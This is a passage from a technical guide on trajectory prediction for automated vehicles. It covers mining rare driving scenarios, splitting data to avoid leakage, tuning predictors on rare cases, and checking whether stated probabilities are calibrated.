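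Newer tools search driving logs for scenarios that match a written description. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model to turn the description into search code and a vision-language model to check visual cues. It also runs the code on real logs and uses the results to correct it. In the 2026 Argoverse 2 competition, the method scored 77.21 for finding the right moments, on a scale where guessing scores about 50. It scored only 36.38 on a stricter measure that also requires finding the right road users, so people still have to check the search results.

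### Searching for outliers

A search by measure or description finds only what the team thought to look for. Sonntag, Vater and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, looked instead for driving unlike the rest of their data. They cut drone recordings of seven German motorway entrances and exits into about 100,000 segments of up to ten seconds. Neural networks compressed each segment into a short list of numbers, placing similar segments close together. Each segment's outlier score was its distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour.

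About 15 segments were clear outliers. Two were data errors, one of them a vehicle that appeared to drive backwards at high speed. The real events included a truck that abandoned its exit and drove slowly back onto the motorway, and a car that crossed several lanes and a solid line to stop on the emergency lane. Sonntag and colleagues showed 21 developers of automated driving the outliers, without the data errors, mixed with ten random segments. The developers rated the random segments as fairly normal, but their ratings of the outliers were spread quite evenly from normal to very unusual. About 80 per cent of them thought that at least one of the 25 segments was an edge case. Finding one edge case among 25 segments is weak evidence, and nobody tested whether a predictor performed poorly on them.

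Ding and Zhao (2024), in *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, come closer to measuring difficulty. They estimate how common each trajectory's beginning is, and how common the whole trajectory is. By the rules of probability:

log p(future given past) = log p(whole trajectory) − log p(past)

Their score follows this formula, with an adjustable weight on the last term. A trajectory scores low if it starts in an ordinary way and continues in an unusual one. They tested the method on 2,000 US motorway trajectories, each with three seconds of past and five of future. The 5 per cent it selected had prediction errors up to 108 per cent above average. These included sudden braking and cancelled lane changes, where, as with the driveway car, the driver begins one manoeuvre and ends up doing another. The method needs no predictor, so its selection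 isn't tied to one model's weaknesses, but it does need the future part of each trajectory.

### Crash and near-crash records

Crash records show real people in danger. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) describes a predictor built on trajectories from real crashes. For the hardest tenth of cases, it reports an average error of 0.016 metres and an end-point error of 2.667 metres. These figures are hard to believe because the end-point error alone would push the average above 0.016 metres unless each forecast had more than 160 time steps.

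Usable crash data are scarce. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that accident datasets generally contain dashcam-style video or raw readings from the car's event recorder, without the precise trajectories needed for training, and that the widely used public motion datasets deliberately exclude collisions and near-collisions. Near-crashes are more plentiful, and Rahmani and colleagues describe a study that detected them from changes in speed, acceleration, turning rate and pedal position shortly before the event.

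Crash records also omit encounters that ended without a crash. They can show how a car at a driveway was hit, but not how many cars in the same position stopped or pulled out safely.

### People in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues built their own set by having twelve volunteers, aged 22 to 43, drive through virtual traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The volunteers sat in a full vehicle cab on a moving platform and drove four 30-minute sessions, choosing their own routes. One withdrew with motion sickness. An algorithm repeatedly picked the surrounding vehicle that posed the highest collision risk and made it cut in, merge or brake in front of the volunteer, who had to avoid a collision.

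The experiment produced 22.5 hours of driving and 2,088 events, each covering five seconds before and after the hazard began. After removing anomalies, Wang and colleagues kept 1,879 safety-critical events, of which 60 per cent were cut-ins, 22 per cent rear-end conflicts and 18 per cent merges. The volunteers collided in 717 of these 1,879 events, or 38 per cent.

This method records real people's evasive manoeuvres with exact trajectories and no risk of injury. But the drivers faced 2,088 hazards in 22.5 hours, or one every 39 seconds. People who face emergencies that often are presumably more alert than ordinary commuters, and they know that a crash will not hurt them. An algorithm drove the vehicles that caused the hazards, so the dataset is better evidence of how people respond to danger than of how they create it. The dataset contains no driveway scenario.

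Wang and colleagues also used the set to measure how much harder such events are to predict. They report that the average error of a leading predictor, MTR, rose from 0.516 metres on ordinary Waymo data to 1.940 metres on their safety-critical data. Their more detailed results for the same model show where the second figure comes from:

| Outcome of the event | Share of events | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) |
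|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 62% | 0.888 | 2.167 |
| Collision in 1 s | 14% | 0.123 | 0.223 |
| Collision in 2 s | 13% | 0.593 | 1.471 |
| Collision in 5 s | 11% | 1.940 | 5.186 |

The headline figure applies only to the smallest group. Error grows with forecast length, so the groups are hard to compare with each other or with the Waymo figure. The set is probably harder than ordinary driving, but the near-fourfold increase overstates the difference for most of its events.

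### Generated scenarios

Computers can also generate scenarios without a human driver, and Rahmani and colleagues describe several approaches. In importance sampling, engineers draw scenario parameters, such as the speed and gap of a car cutting in, mostly from the ranges likely to cause trouble. In adversarial generation, an algorithm changes the other road users' behaviour until the ego vehicle fails. Recent diffusion models, which turn random noise into structured scenes, let engineers specify conditions such as road type or risk level. Generating scenarios costs little and can cover situations that no fleet has recorded, but the simulated drivers may be more aggressive than any real person.

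In May 2026, Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, described its own tools for mining and generating scenarios, and the details here are the company's account. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a tool called Meteor searches millions of hours of driving video for recurring failures and ignores one-off combinations that nobody could train against. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains the steps. Meteor proposes a cause for a failure, such as a pedestrian's legs being hidden, and writes search queries for similar scenes. It then runs the model on the scenes it finds. If the model does significantly worse on them than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the scenes on for training. A second tool, Genario, generates photorealistic variations of confirmed failures, for example at night or in snow.

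Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that collecting more data is too slow on its own. If error is inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of the amount of data, reducing it 10,000-fold takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Neither post reports how much the tools reduced failures, and most of their examples concern perception, such as undetected pedestrians and debris.

Meteor's test for a real weakness would also need to change for a trajectory predictor. A car in a driveway that might stop or pull out is harder to forecast than a car in steady traffic, so even a perfect predictor would have above-average errors on it. The team would have to compare the predictor's error with the lowest achievable error for that scenario.

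### Hindsight, unrealistic drivers and lost frequencies

*CDKFormer* (2025) notes that researchers commonly pick difficult trajectories by the prediction error of a trained model or a Kalman filter, a simple motion estimator. This selects cases by their outcome, which can make a predictor with accurate probabilities look overconfident. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 cars in driveways a 90 per cent chance of pulling out, and 900 of them do, so its probabilities are exactly right. The 100 cases with the largest errors are the cars that did not pull out. In a test set made up of only those cases, the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance to something that never happens.

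The remedy is to select scenarios using only information available to the ego vehicle at the time of the forecast. The rule might be "a car is moving slowly out of a driveway within 50 metres, and the ego vehicle is travelling above 40 mph". The team then keeps every matching case, whatever happened next. This doesn't work for crash records unless the team can also find comparable encounters without a crash.

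A team that uses simulated traffic should compare its speeds, gaps and braking with real recordings of the same kind of encounter. If simulated cars stop at a driveway more abruptly than real cars do, the predictor will learn to rely on a cue that real drivers don't give. Rahmani and colleagues also recommend using real data to check whether scenarios devised by experts occur at all.

Every method that favours rare cases changes their frequency, so the team must record how often each type occurs on real roads. Suppose that hedges hide the cars at 5 per cent of real driveway encounters, but the team has collected enough of these to make up half of its test set. The predictor is badly wrong in one in 200 encounters with a hedge and one in 5,000 without:

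| | Share of test set | Share of real encounters | Weight | Rate of badly wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| No hedge | 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 0.0002 |

The raw failure rate on the test set is 0.0026, well above the limit of 0.001. Weighting each encounter by its real-world share divided by its share of the test set gives 0.00044, which is within the limit. Without the real-world shares, the team can't tell whether the predictor passes. Generated scenarios have no natural frequency, so the team can use them to find failures but not to estimate how often those failures happen on the road.

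### Four separate sets

Yao notes that public motion datasets usually come in three separate parts, for training, validation and testing, with the test futures kept secret. In machine learning, "validation" means choosing between versions of a model, which here counts as tuning. A team that must also check probabilities and driving behaviour needs four sets:

| Set | Purpose | Contents |
|---|---|---|
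| Tuning | Train the predictor and choose between versions | Many rare scenarios, including generated ones |
| Probability calibration | Compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies and correct them | Real encounters in natural proportions, or with known weights |
| Verification | Test the finished predictor against its specification | Enough independent encounters for each requirement, with known weights |
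| Validation | Test the driving that results from the predictions | Scenes from across the ODD |

Tuning and probability calibration need separate data because a network tends to be more confident about cases it has trained on, so a correction fitted to those cases would be wrong for new ones. Verification needs its own data so that the predictor isn't tested on cases that shaped it. Validation scenes must be new too, or the vehicle may drive well only because its predictor was fitted to them. The verification set should get its share of encounters first, since it needs about 3,000. Scripted test scenarios can supplement these encounters but not replace them.

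The team should split the data by drive and by place, never by frame. An Argoverse 2 scene has 110 frames, so two scenes that start a tenth of a second apart share 109 of them, and a random split would put near-copies on both sides of the split. Using several vehicles from one recording as the ego vehicle causes the same problem. Sonntag and colleagues did this with each vehicle in turn, which turned 16 hours of footage into about 210 hours of driving, but two cars travelling side by side give two records of much the same event.

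Tuning and verification data should come from different places because a predictor can memorise a place. If the same driveway appears in both sets, the predictor may pass verification by learning that cars stop there, without learning to judge the cars. One way to prevent this is to assign each area of the map and each drive to one set, then keep only the parts of a drive that fall within its own set's area. This wastes data unless the team plans its drives to stay within one area. All simulator events from one volunteer should go in the same set, and generated variations should stay with the scene they came from. The team should split the data before any tuning or generation.

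Leakage between the sets leaves signs that a team can look for:

- The same vehicle track, or the same place and time, appears in two sets.
- Many verification cases have a nearly identical neighbour in the tuning set. The distance measure that Sonntag and colleagues used to find outliers can also find these near-copies.
- Errors are small for verification cases that closely resemble tuning cases and rise sharply for the rest.
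- The predictor does much worse on new drives in a new area than on the verification set, although the scenarios are similar.
- The predictor is right about things it could not have foreseen. If some driveway cars stop without any visible cue, and the predictor gives a high probability of stopping to exactly those cars, it has probably seen their recordings before.

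## Tuning the model on rare scenarios without spoiling it elsewhere

Once the tuning set is ready, engineers can calibrate the network's parameters by training or fine-tuning it. Networks trained in the ordinary way perform poorly in rare scenarios. The remedies often increase errors on everyday driving or produce probabilities that no longer match real frequencies.

### Why average error neglects rare cases

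Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss over all examples, where the loss grows with the prediction error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car starts to pull out and then stops in 100 of 10,000 recorded driveway encounters. The predictor's error is 5 metres on those 100 and 0.5 metres on the rest. Halving the error on the stopping cars lowers the average error by 2.5 centimetres. Cutting the error on the rest by 5 per cent lowers it by almost as much, and is usually easier because there are 99 times as many examples to learn from.

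Rarity also affects the predicted probabilities, but a low probability may be correct. If one car in 100 stops and nothing distinguishes it beforehand, the right probability of stopping is 1 per cent. Tuning should help the predictor recognise the signs of stopping and forecast the stopping path accurately, without making it treat stops as common.

### Oversampling, weighting and fine-tuning

Oversampling repeats the rare examples. If each of the 100 stopping cars appears 99 times, they make up half of the training data, but the network may memorise them. A variant called SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between similar rare ones. Undersampling discards ordinary examples instead, which can leave too few to learn from. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, undersampled a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one. The average gap between predicted probabilities and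 observed frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because only about 50 training examples remained.

Weighting leaves the data alone and multiplies each example's loss:

weighted loss = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / N

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, wᵢ is its weight and N is the number of examples. A weight of 99 for each stopping car and 1 for every other car gives the two groups equal influence, which on average has the same effect as copying. Weights can also vary with a continuous measure such as collision risk.

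Engineers fine-tune a trained predictor by continuing to train it, in small steps, on a set of critical scenarios. They need to mix in ordinary driving, or the predictor will get worse at predicting it. A predictor tuned only on the simulator dataset described earlier, which contains many collisions, would predict collisions far too often.

Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) present a training method in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*. During training, it finds rare samples on which the predictor fails, generates variations of them and adds these to the data. They report better accuracy on both rare and ordinary samples in the Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets, so improving accuracy on rare samples does not always reduce it on ordinary ones.

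Simple oversampling does less well in a comparison by Rao and colleagues on recordings of pedestrians. They ranked the samples by the error of an existing predictor, Trajectron++, and measured each method's end-point error (minFDE) on the hardest 1 per cent and on the 95 per cent outside the hardest twentieth:

| Method | Hardest 1% (m) | Easiest 95% (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.54 | 0.26 |
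| Oversampling | 2.17 | 0.41 |
| Weighting | 2.47 | 0.26 |
| Contrastive learning (2021) | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| SAIL (2026) | 1.69 | 0.25 |

Oversampling cut the error on the hardest cases by 15 per cent but raised it by 58 per cent on the easiest. Weighting barely changed the error on either.

### Contrastive learning and SAIL

A predictor compresses each scene into a list of numbers, called features, and forecasts from them. If most scenes are ordinary, a rare one may end up with nearly the same features as a common one and receive the same forecast. Contrastive learning adds a loss that makes the features of similar scenes more alike and those of different scenes less alike. Makansi and colleagues applied it to rare trajectories in 2021. FEND (2023) and TrACT (2024) followed, and *AMD* (2025) describes another such method.

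In SAIL, the method from Rao and colleagues, a small network uses their three scores for prediction error, collision risk and complexity of motion to choose how to alter a copy of the trajectory, for instance by hiding some points or keeping only part of it. The contrastive loss then trains the predictor to give the original and the copy similar features. After ten passes through the data, SAIL also sorts the features into five clusters, which it updates every five passes, and pulls members of the same cluster together, with most weight on those still far apart.

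SAIL also trains the predictor to estimate the three scores from the scene, which gives it additional risk features. When Rao and colleagues removed this part, the end-point error on the hardest 1 per cent of the nuScenes driving dataset rose by a third.

On those cases SAIL's error two seconds ahead was 1.58 metres, 29 per cent below the best earlier method's. But those cases were ranked by Trajectron++'s errors. When Rao and colleagues ranked the cases for each model by its own errors over six seconds, SAIL's lead on the worst 1 per cent shrank to 8 per cent, and its error there was 17 metres.

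The gains are also uneven across risk groups and manoeuvres. These are the end-point errors six seconds ahead, compared with Q-EANet, a 2024 predictor:

| Group | Q-EANet (m) | SAIL (m) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 1.65 | 1.50 | 9% |
| Riskiest 5% | 1.45 | 1.40 | 3% |
| Other 95% by risk | 0.86 | 0.79 | 8% |
| Abrupt lane changes | 1.64 | 1.41 | 14% |
| Abrupt deceleration | 1.15 | 1.08 | 6% |
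| Normal driving | 0.89 | 0.78 | 12% |

SAIL improved less for the riskiest 5 per cent, and for cars that brake abruptly, than for ordinary driving. One second ahead, its end-point error in the risk groups was only 1 or 2 centimetres lower, and its average error was slightly worse in most of them. These small differences deserve little weight, because the published overall errors do not equal the weighted averages of the group errors.

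One reason may be that hard cases and dangerous cases mostly don't overlap. Rao and colleagues compared the 5 per cent of cases with the largest prediction errors to the 5 per cent with the highest collision risk. Only 1.4 per cent of the combined set belonged to both groups, against about 2.6 per cent expected by chance. Tuning on a predictor's largest errors may therefore reach few of the dangerous encounters.

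These results also don't show whether the predictor ranks its paths well, because SAIL outputs 25 paths and the metric counts only the best. On the full nuScenes test, its end-point error was 2.42 metres for the best of five paths and 6.45 metres for a single path. Rao and colleagues describe one failure, much like that of the driveway car, in which a car stops at a junction but the predictor has it driving on. They attribute this to missing information about the traffic signal.

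### SafeShift

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, trained predictors on ordinary scenes and tested them on critical ones. Recorded collisions are scarce, so they also looked for danger that somebody had averted. They used about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset and scored them in four steps:

1. They measured each road user's own motion, such as speed and acceleration, and its relation to others, such as time to collision. For each measure they kept the most dangerous value over the whole scene and added these up with fixed weights.
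2. They replaced each road user's recorded future with one in which it carried on along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, and scored that path against everyone else's recorded paths.
3. They kept the higher of the two scores, so a car that braked just in time still counted as dangerous.
4. They combined the scores into one for the scene, giving more weight to road users near those whose paths the model had to predict, and adjusting for how many were present.

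The highest-scoring 20 per cent of scenes formed the test set, and the rest were for training and for choosing between versions. The driveway encounter would probably score high even without a crash, because a car continuing at constant speed would have entered the ego vehicle's lane.

Stoler and colleagues tested MTR, then the leading predictor on the Waymo benchmark, and A-VRNN, an older design. Their collision rate is the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the recorded paths of other road users. The ADE figures are for the best predicted path.

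| | Collision rate, ordinary | Collision rate, critical | ADE, ordinary (m) | ADE, critical (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths | 0.005 | 0.017 | – | – |
| MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| MTR with remedy | 0.037 | 0.086 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| A-VRNN with remedy | 0.039 | 0.093 | 1.76 | 1.91 |

Both predictors' collision rates more than doubled on critical scenes, while MTR's average error grew by only 2 centimetres. A team that checked only displacement errors would have seen almost no change.

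Critical scenes are harder for any model, so the doubling does not show that leaving them out of training made the predictors worse. MTR's average rate, weighted by the sizes of the two groups, is about 0.055 (0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100), compared with 0.061 when it was trained and tested on random mixtures of scenes. The comparison is rough because the published rates average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it gives no sign that leaving out the critical scenes made MTR worse.

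The remedy weights each road user's loss by its danger score, using the formula above. It also gives the predictor the score from the constant-speed path as an input, which can be computed on the road because it needs only past motion. A collision loss then raises the probability of the predicted path that collides least with other road users' recorded paths. Together, these changes cut the collision rate on critical scenes by 14 per cent for MTR and 6 per cent for A-VRNN, but both rates remained far above the recorded rate of 0.017. They also raised MTR's average error on ordinary scenes by 15 per cent, while A-VRNN's fell.

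When Stoler and colleagues tested the parts separately on MTR, the danger scores alone raised the collision rate by 3 per cent, and the collision loss alone cut it by 7 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the collision loss, which is the hardest part to justify because it rewards a path for avoiding others even when the recorded driver did not. At the driveway, it would favour "stops" whenever the ego vehicle was about to pass, including the times when the car pulled out. The collision rate may then fall while the predictor misses the danger that the planner needs to know about.

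### What oversampling does to the probabilities

Suppose 1 per cent of cars at driveways start to pull out and then stop, and engineers oversample these cars to 50 per cent of the training data. If the tuned predictor then gives a car a 90 per cent probability of stopping, the correct probability at the true frequencies is about 8 per cent.

The correction uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of stopping after seeing the car's behaviour are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more common that behaviour is among cars that stop. Oversampling changes only the odds beforehand, so dividing by the training odds and multiplying by the true odds undoes it:

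correct odds = model's odds × (true odds of the manoeuvre ÷ its odds in the training data)

correct odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × (1/99 ÷ 1/1) = 9/99 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, and counting cars gives the same answer. Suppose 90 per cent of the cars that stop hesitate briefly, as do 10 per cent of those that don't stop. In balanced data, 90 of every 100 hesitating cars stop. In 10,000 real encounters, 100 cars stop and 90 of them hesitate, but 990 of the 9,900 cars that don't stop also hesitate, so only 90 of the 1,080 hesitating cars stop.

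This error is dangerous because the planner would rely on the prediction that hesitating cars will stop, and would carry on in 990 encounters in which the car pulls out, the reverse of the Las Vegas failure.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule for two outcomes. The correction is a constant shift in the log-odds, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) also notes, and here it is ln 99, or about 4.6. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found nearly the same number by simulation. They balanced artificial datasets with a 1 per cent event rate before training, and the resulting models overstated the log-odds by a median of 4.5 or more.

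The correction fails in several situations:

- **The rare examples have changed.** Elkan's proof assumes that stopping cars in the training data are like stopping cars on the road. Exact copies satisfy this, but interpolated or generated examples may not, nor do only the most dramatic stops. When Liu applied the correction after SMOTE, the calibration error went from 0.090 to 0.096. Refitting the probabilities on separate real data cut it to 0.026.
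- **The true frequency is uncertain.** If 2 per cent of cars stop instead of 1, the corrected probability is 16 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent do, it is 4 per cent.
- **The model is wrong even for its own training data.** van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that a constant shift repaired the average, but many models still gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1.
- **There is no single frequency to undo.** Continuous danger weights and collision losses change the probabilities in ways that a ratio of two frequencies cannot reverse.

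In all these cases the team has to refit the probabilities on the probability calibration set.

Oversampling also may not be worth the trouble. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, it did not help models distinguish cases with the event from cases without it, and lowering the probability threshold caught the rare cases about as well. Elkan likewise recommended training on unaltered data and adjusting the decision. Both worked with simpler models than trajectory predictors. A trajectory predictor must also learn the shape of a rare path, and extra examples may help with that. A team could train the model to predict paths on enriched data, then refit only the probabilities on data in natural proportions.

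### Before accepting a tuned model

Engineers should compare the old and new predictors on the same ordinary drives and decide in advance how much extra error they will accept, in metres as well as per cent. On the easiest 95 per cent of nuScenes cases, SAIL's average error was 14 per cent higher than FEND's, but the difference was 2 centimetres. MTR's error rose by 11 centimetres after the SafeShift remedy, which matters more, particularly if the increase is on cars directly ahead. Averaging the error separately by manoeuvre and by distance from the ego vehicle would show where it increased.

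They should also count false alarms. Suppose the rare manoeuvre is a waiting car suddenly pulling out in front of the ego vehicle, and the other numbers are the same as before. A planner that brakes hard at any probability above 50 per cent would brake in 1,080 of 10,000 encounters, 990 of them needlessly, and each time a driver behind might not stop in time. Replaying ordinary drives through the original and tuned predictors, with the planner connected, shows how many extra brakings the tuning causes. Even with corrected probabilities, someone must choose a threshold for acting. Acting at 10 per cent means up to nine needless interventions for each necessary one, which may be reasonable for easing off the accelerator but not for an emergency stop.

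The last check uses kinds of critical cases that the team did not tune on. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) sorted scenes by the situations of the ego vehicle and the road users around it, then kept certain combinations out of training. A leading predictor's error on the new combinations was 5.0 per cent higher in one setting and 14.7 per cent higher in a harder one. Changes to the network reduced these gaps to 2.8 and 11.5 per cent. For the driveway predictor, the team might tune on cars and hold out vans, or tune on private driveways and hold out petrol station exits. If errors decrease only for the kinds used in tuning, the predictor has probably learned those scenes without learning how drivers hesitate. The cases in this check count as tuning data, so they must stay out of the verification set.

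## Checking whether the stated probabilities are right

Tuning can leave a predictor with accurate paths but wrong probabilities. Engineers can check the probabilities by comparing them with what road users did in the probability calibration set. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), research on motion prediction rarely includes this check. The method of comparison depends on the type of output. Predictors usually give each mode a probability, and many also put a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, around each predicted position to describe how far away the true position may lie.

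### Mode probabilities

The test needs an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "the front of the car enters the ego vehicle's lane within three seconds". Many predictors output paths without manoeuvre labels, so engineers match the recorded path to the nearest predicted one. They also need a "none of these" outcome for recorded paths far from all the predictions, because otherwise one predicted path would always count as correct. As in the tests against the target, each encounter counts once.

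Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, for example ten bins that are each 10 points wide.
2. For each bin m, calculate the average stated probability cₘ and the share fₘ of cases in which the event happened.
3. Plot fₘ against cₘ.

The plot is called a reliability diagram. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. If predictions made at 80 per cent come true 60 per cent of the time, their point lies below it. The diagram doesn't show how many cases are in each bin, so engineers should print the counts beside the points. Lane (2025) adds error bars in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

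Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases nₘ in each bin, out of n in total:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |fₘ − cₘ|

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin.

Guo and colleagues apply these formulas only to the most probable outcome. Lane warns that this may not be enough in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome can have severe consequences. With two modes the distinction hardly matters, because the probabilities add up to one. With six, the predictor could be well calibrated on its top mode and still give "stops" a probability of 1 per cent when cars stop 5 per cent of the time. Each manoeuvre the planner relies on therefore needs its own diagram.

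The number of bins also changes the result, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binning can miss some errors entirely. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero, because chance pushes ECE upwards. If a predictor correctly assigns an event a probability of 50 per cent in each of 100 encounters, the observed frequency will still differ from 50 per cent by about 4 points on average. A team comparing the ECE of a small group with that of a large group may mistake this noise for a real difference.

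### A 35-point error that the average hides

The main weakness of ECE for rare scenarios is that it weights errors by number of cases, so a large error in a rare scenario barely changes the overall score. For example, a test set of 100,000 predictions might include 200 for cars edging out of driveways, each given a 95 per cent chance of pulling out. If those probabilities were right, about ten of the 200 cars would stop, but in this example 80 do.

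The gap is 35 points (95 − 60), but it adds only 200/100,000 × 0.35 = 0.0007 to the ECE. If the other predictions are off by 1 point on average, the total ECE is about 0.0107. Completely correcting the driveway probabilities would lower it to about 0.0100, a change few readers would notice.

Even that small contribution assumes that the driveway cases have a bin to themselves. In practice they share one with other 95 per cent predictions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel:

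| Predictions at 95% | Cases | Came true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars edging out of driveways | 200 | 120 | 60.0% |
| All others | 19,800 | 18,880 | 95.4% |
| Whole bin | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95.0% |

This bin lies exactly on the diagonal, so it adds nothing to ECE or MCE. Bins with equal numbers of cases, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) presents as a less biased alternative, wouldn't help, because 200 cases would still be averaged with thousands of others.

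Engineers must therefore report calibration separately for each scenario class. They should define the classes before seeing the results and, as when selecting scenarios, use only information available at the time of the forecast. Zoox's fault appeared only above 40 mph, so speed would have been a sensible way to divide the scenarios. Lane also describes a grouping diagram, which splits each bin into the two groups whose frequencies differ most and can reveal classes that nobody thought of.

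Calibration differs between classes of road user in real predictors. *MultiXNet* (2020), which presents a predictor for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, reports that its uncertainties were best calibrated for the types with the most training data and worst for cyclists. The predictor's calibration errors were small and on the cautious side.

Each class also needs a confidence interval. For 120 cars out of 200, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 53 to 67 per cent, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference from the predicted 95 per cent. For 12 out of 20, it runs from 39 to 78 per cent. Small probabilities need more data to check. If the predictor gives "stops" a probability of 1 per cent in each of 100 encounters and two cars stop, the true rate could be from 0.6 to 7 per cent, so the predictor may be right or may understate the risk by up to a factor of seven.

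To estimate the uncertainty in ECE, Lane describes bootstrapping, which draws many new datasets at random from the original, with repeats, and measures how much ECE varies across them. If the encounters come from only a few driveways, engineers should draw whole driveways rather than individual encounters. They should also expect some false alarms, because on average two or three of 50 perfectly calibrated classes will fall outside their 95 per cent intervals by chance.

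### The Brier score and sharpness

A predictor can pass all these tests and still be useless. The one in the first section gives every car in a driveway the same probability of pulling out, equal to the overall share that do. If that share is 60 per cent, every car gets 60 per cent and the ECE is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes of any model that always predicts the base rate. A second predictor, which also uses whether the car is still accelerating, gives half of the cars 90 per cent and the other half 30 per cent, and both figures are correct. Its ECE is also zero, but the planner can now drive on past some cars and slow down for others.

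The second predictor is sharper, meaning that its forecasts are more concentrated. Sharper mode probabilities are nearer 0 or 1, and sharper position forecasts cover smaller regions. Sharpness is only useful together with calibration, since a predictor that wrongly gives every car a probability of 95 per cent is sharper than either of these two.

The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

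Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² / n

It equals a calibration term, (p − f)², plus a refinement term, f × (1 − f), each averaged over the predictions, where f is the frequency of the event among cases with stated probability p:

| Predictor | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

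*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends the calibration term as an alternative to ECE that needs no bins. The term avoids bins only when many cases share exactly the same stated probability. Otherwise engineers still have to group similar values to estimate f, which has the same difficulties as binning for ECE.

The Brier score also looks good for rare events with almost any predictor. If 1 per cent of cars stop, a constant forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0099, so engineers should compare each score with the constant forecast's score for the same class. Because the Brier score averages over all cases, the driveway error is even harder to see in it than in ECE, adding only about 0.0002 to the calibration term.

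### Gaussian path forecasts

A Gaussian forecast gives, for each future time step, a mean position μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the size and direction of an ellipse around the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far the true position x lies from the mean, relative to that ellipse:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If errors along and across the car's path are independent, this is (error along / σ₁)² + (error across / σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the stated standard deviations. If the Gaussian is correct, d² follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom:

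P(d² ≤ c) = 1 − e^(−c/2)

If a predictor's two-dimensional Gaussian forecasts are correct, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² between the predicted mean and the observed position should be below 1.39 in half of all cases, below 4.61 in 90 per cent and below 5.99 in 95 per cent. Engineers calculate d² for every held-out case at a given time step and compare the observed shares with these. If only 80 per cent of the values are below 4.61, the predicted ellipses are too small and the predictor is overconfident.

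In the driveway example from the first section, the predicted "pulls out" path covers 9 metres in three seconds, but the car moves only 1 metre. If the predictor gives a standard deviation of 2 metres along the path, d² is (8/2)² = 16. A correct Gaussian would produce a value this large only about once in 3,000 cases.

A predictor that also offers "stops" needs a different test, because its overall forecast is a mixture of Gaussians and measuring d² from the nearest mode would make it look better than it is. Engineers can calculate how much of the mixture's probability lies at positions with a higher predicted density than the true one. For a calibrated predictor, this figure is below 50 per cent in half of the cases, below 90 per cent in nine out of ten, and so on.

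The chi-squared comparison can miss several errors. Overconfidence in one class can cancel underconfidence in another, just as with modes. The comparison treats each time step separately, so it doesn't test whether whole paths are plausible. Very wide ellipses may also hide a constant error, such as always placing the car a metre too far forward.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the entire distribution. For modes, it is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For a Gaussian position it is:

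NLL = ln(2π) + ½ ln(det Σ) + ½ d²

The middle term penalises large ellipses and the last term penalises misses, so NLL rewards both calibration and sharpness. Guo and colleagues note that the true distribution gives the lowest expected NLL. But the score has no fixed target value. It can be negative, it changes with the unit of length, and a perfect predictor scores worse on difficult traffic than on easy traffic. A few large misses can also dominate the average.

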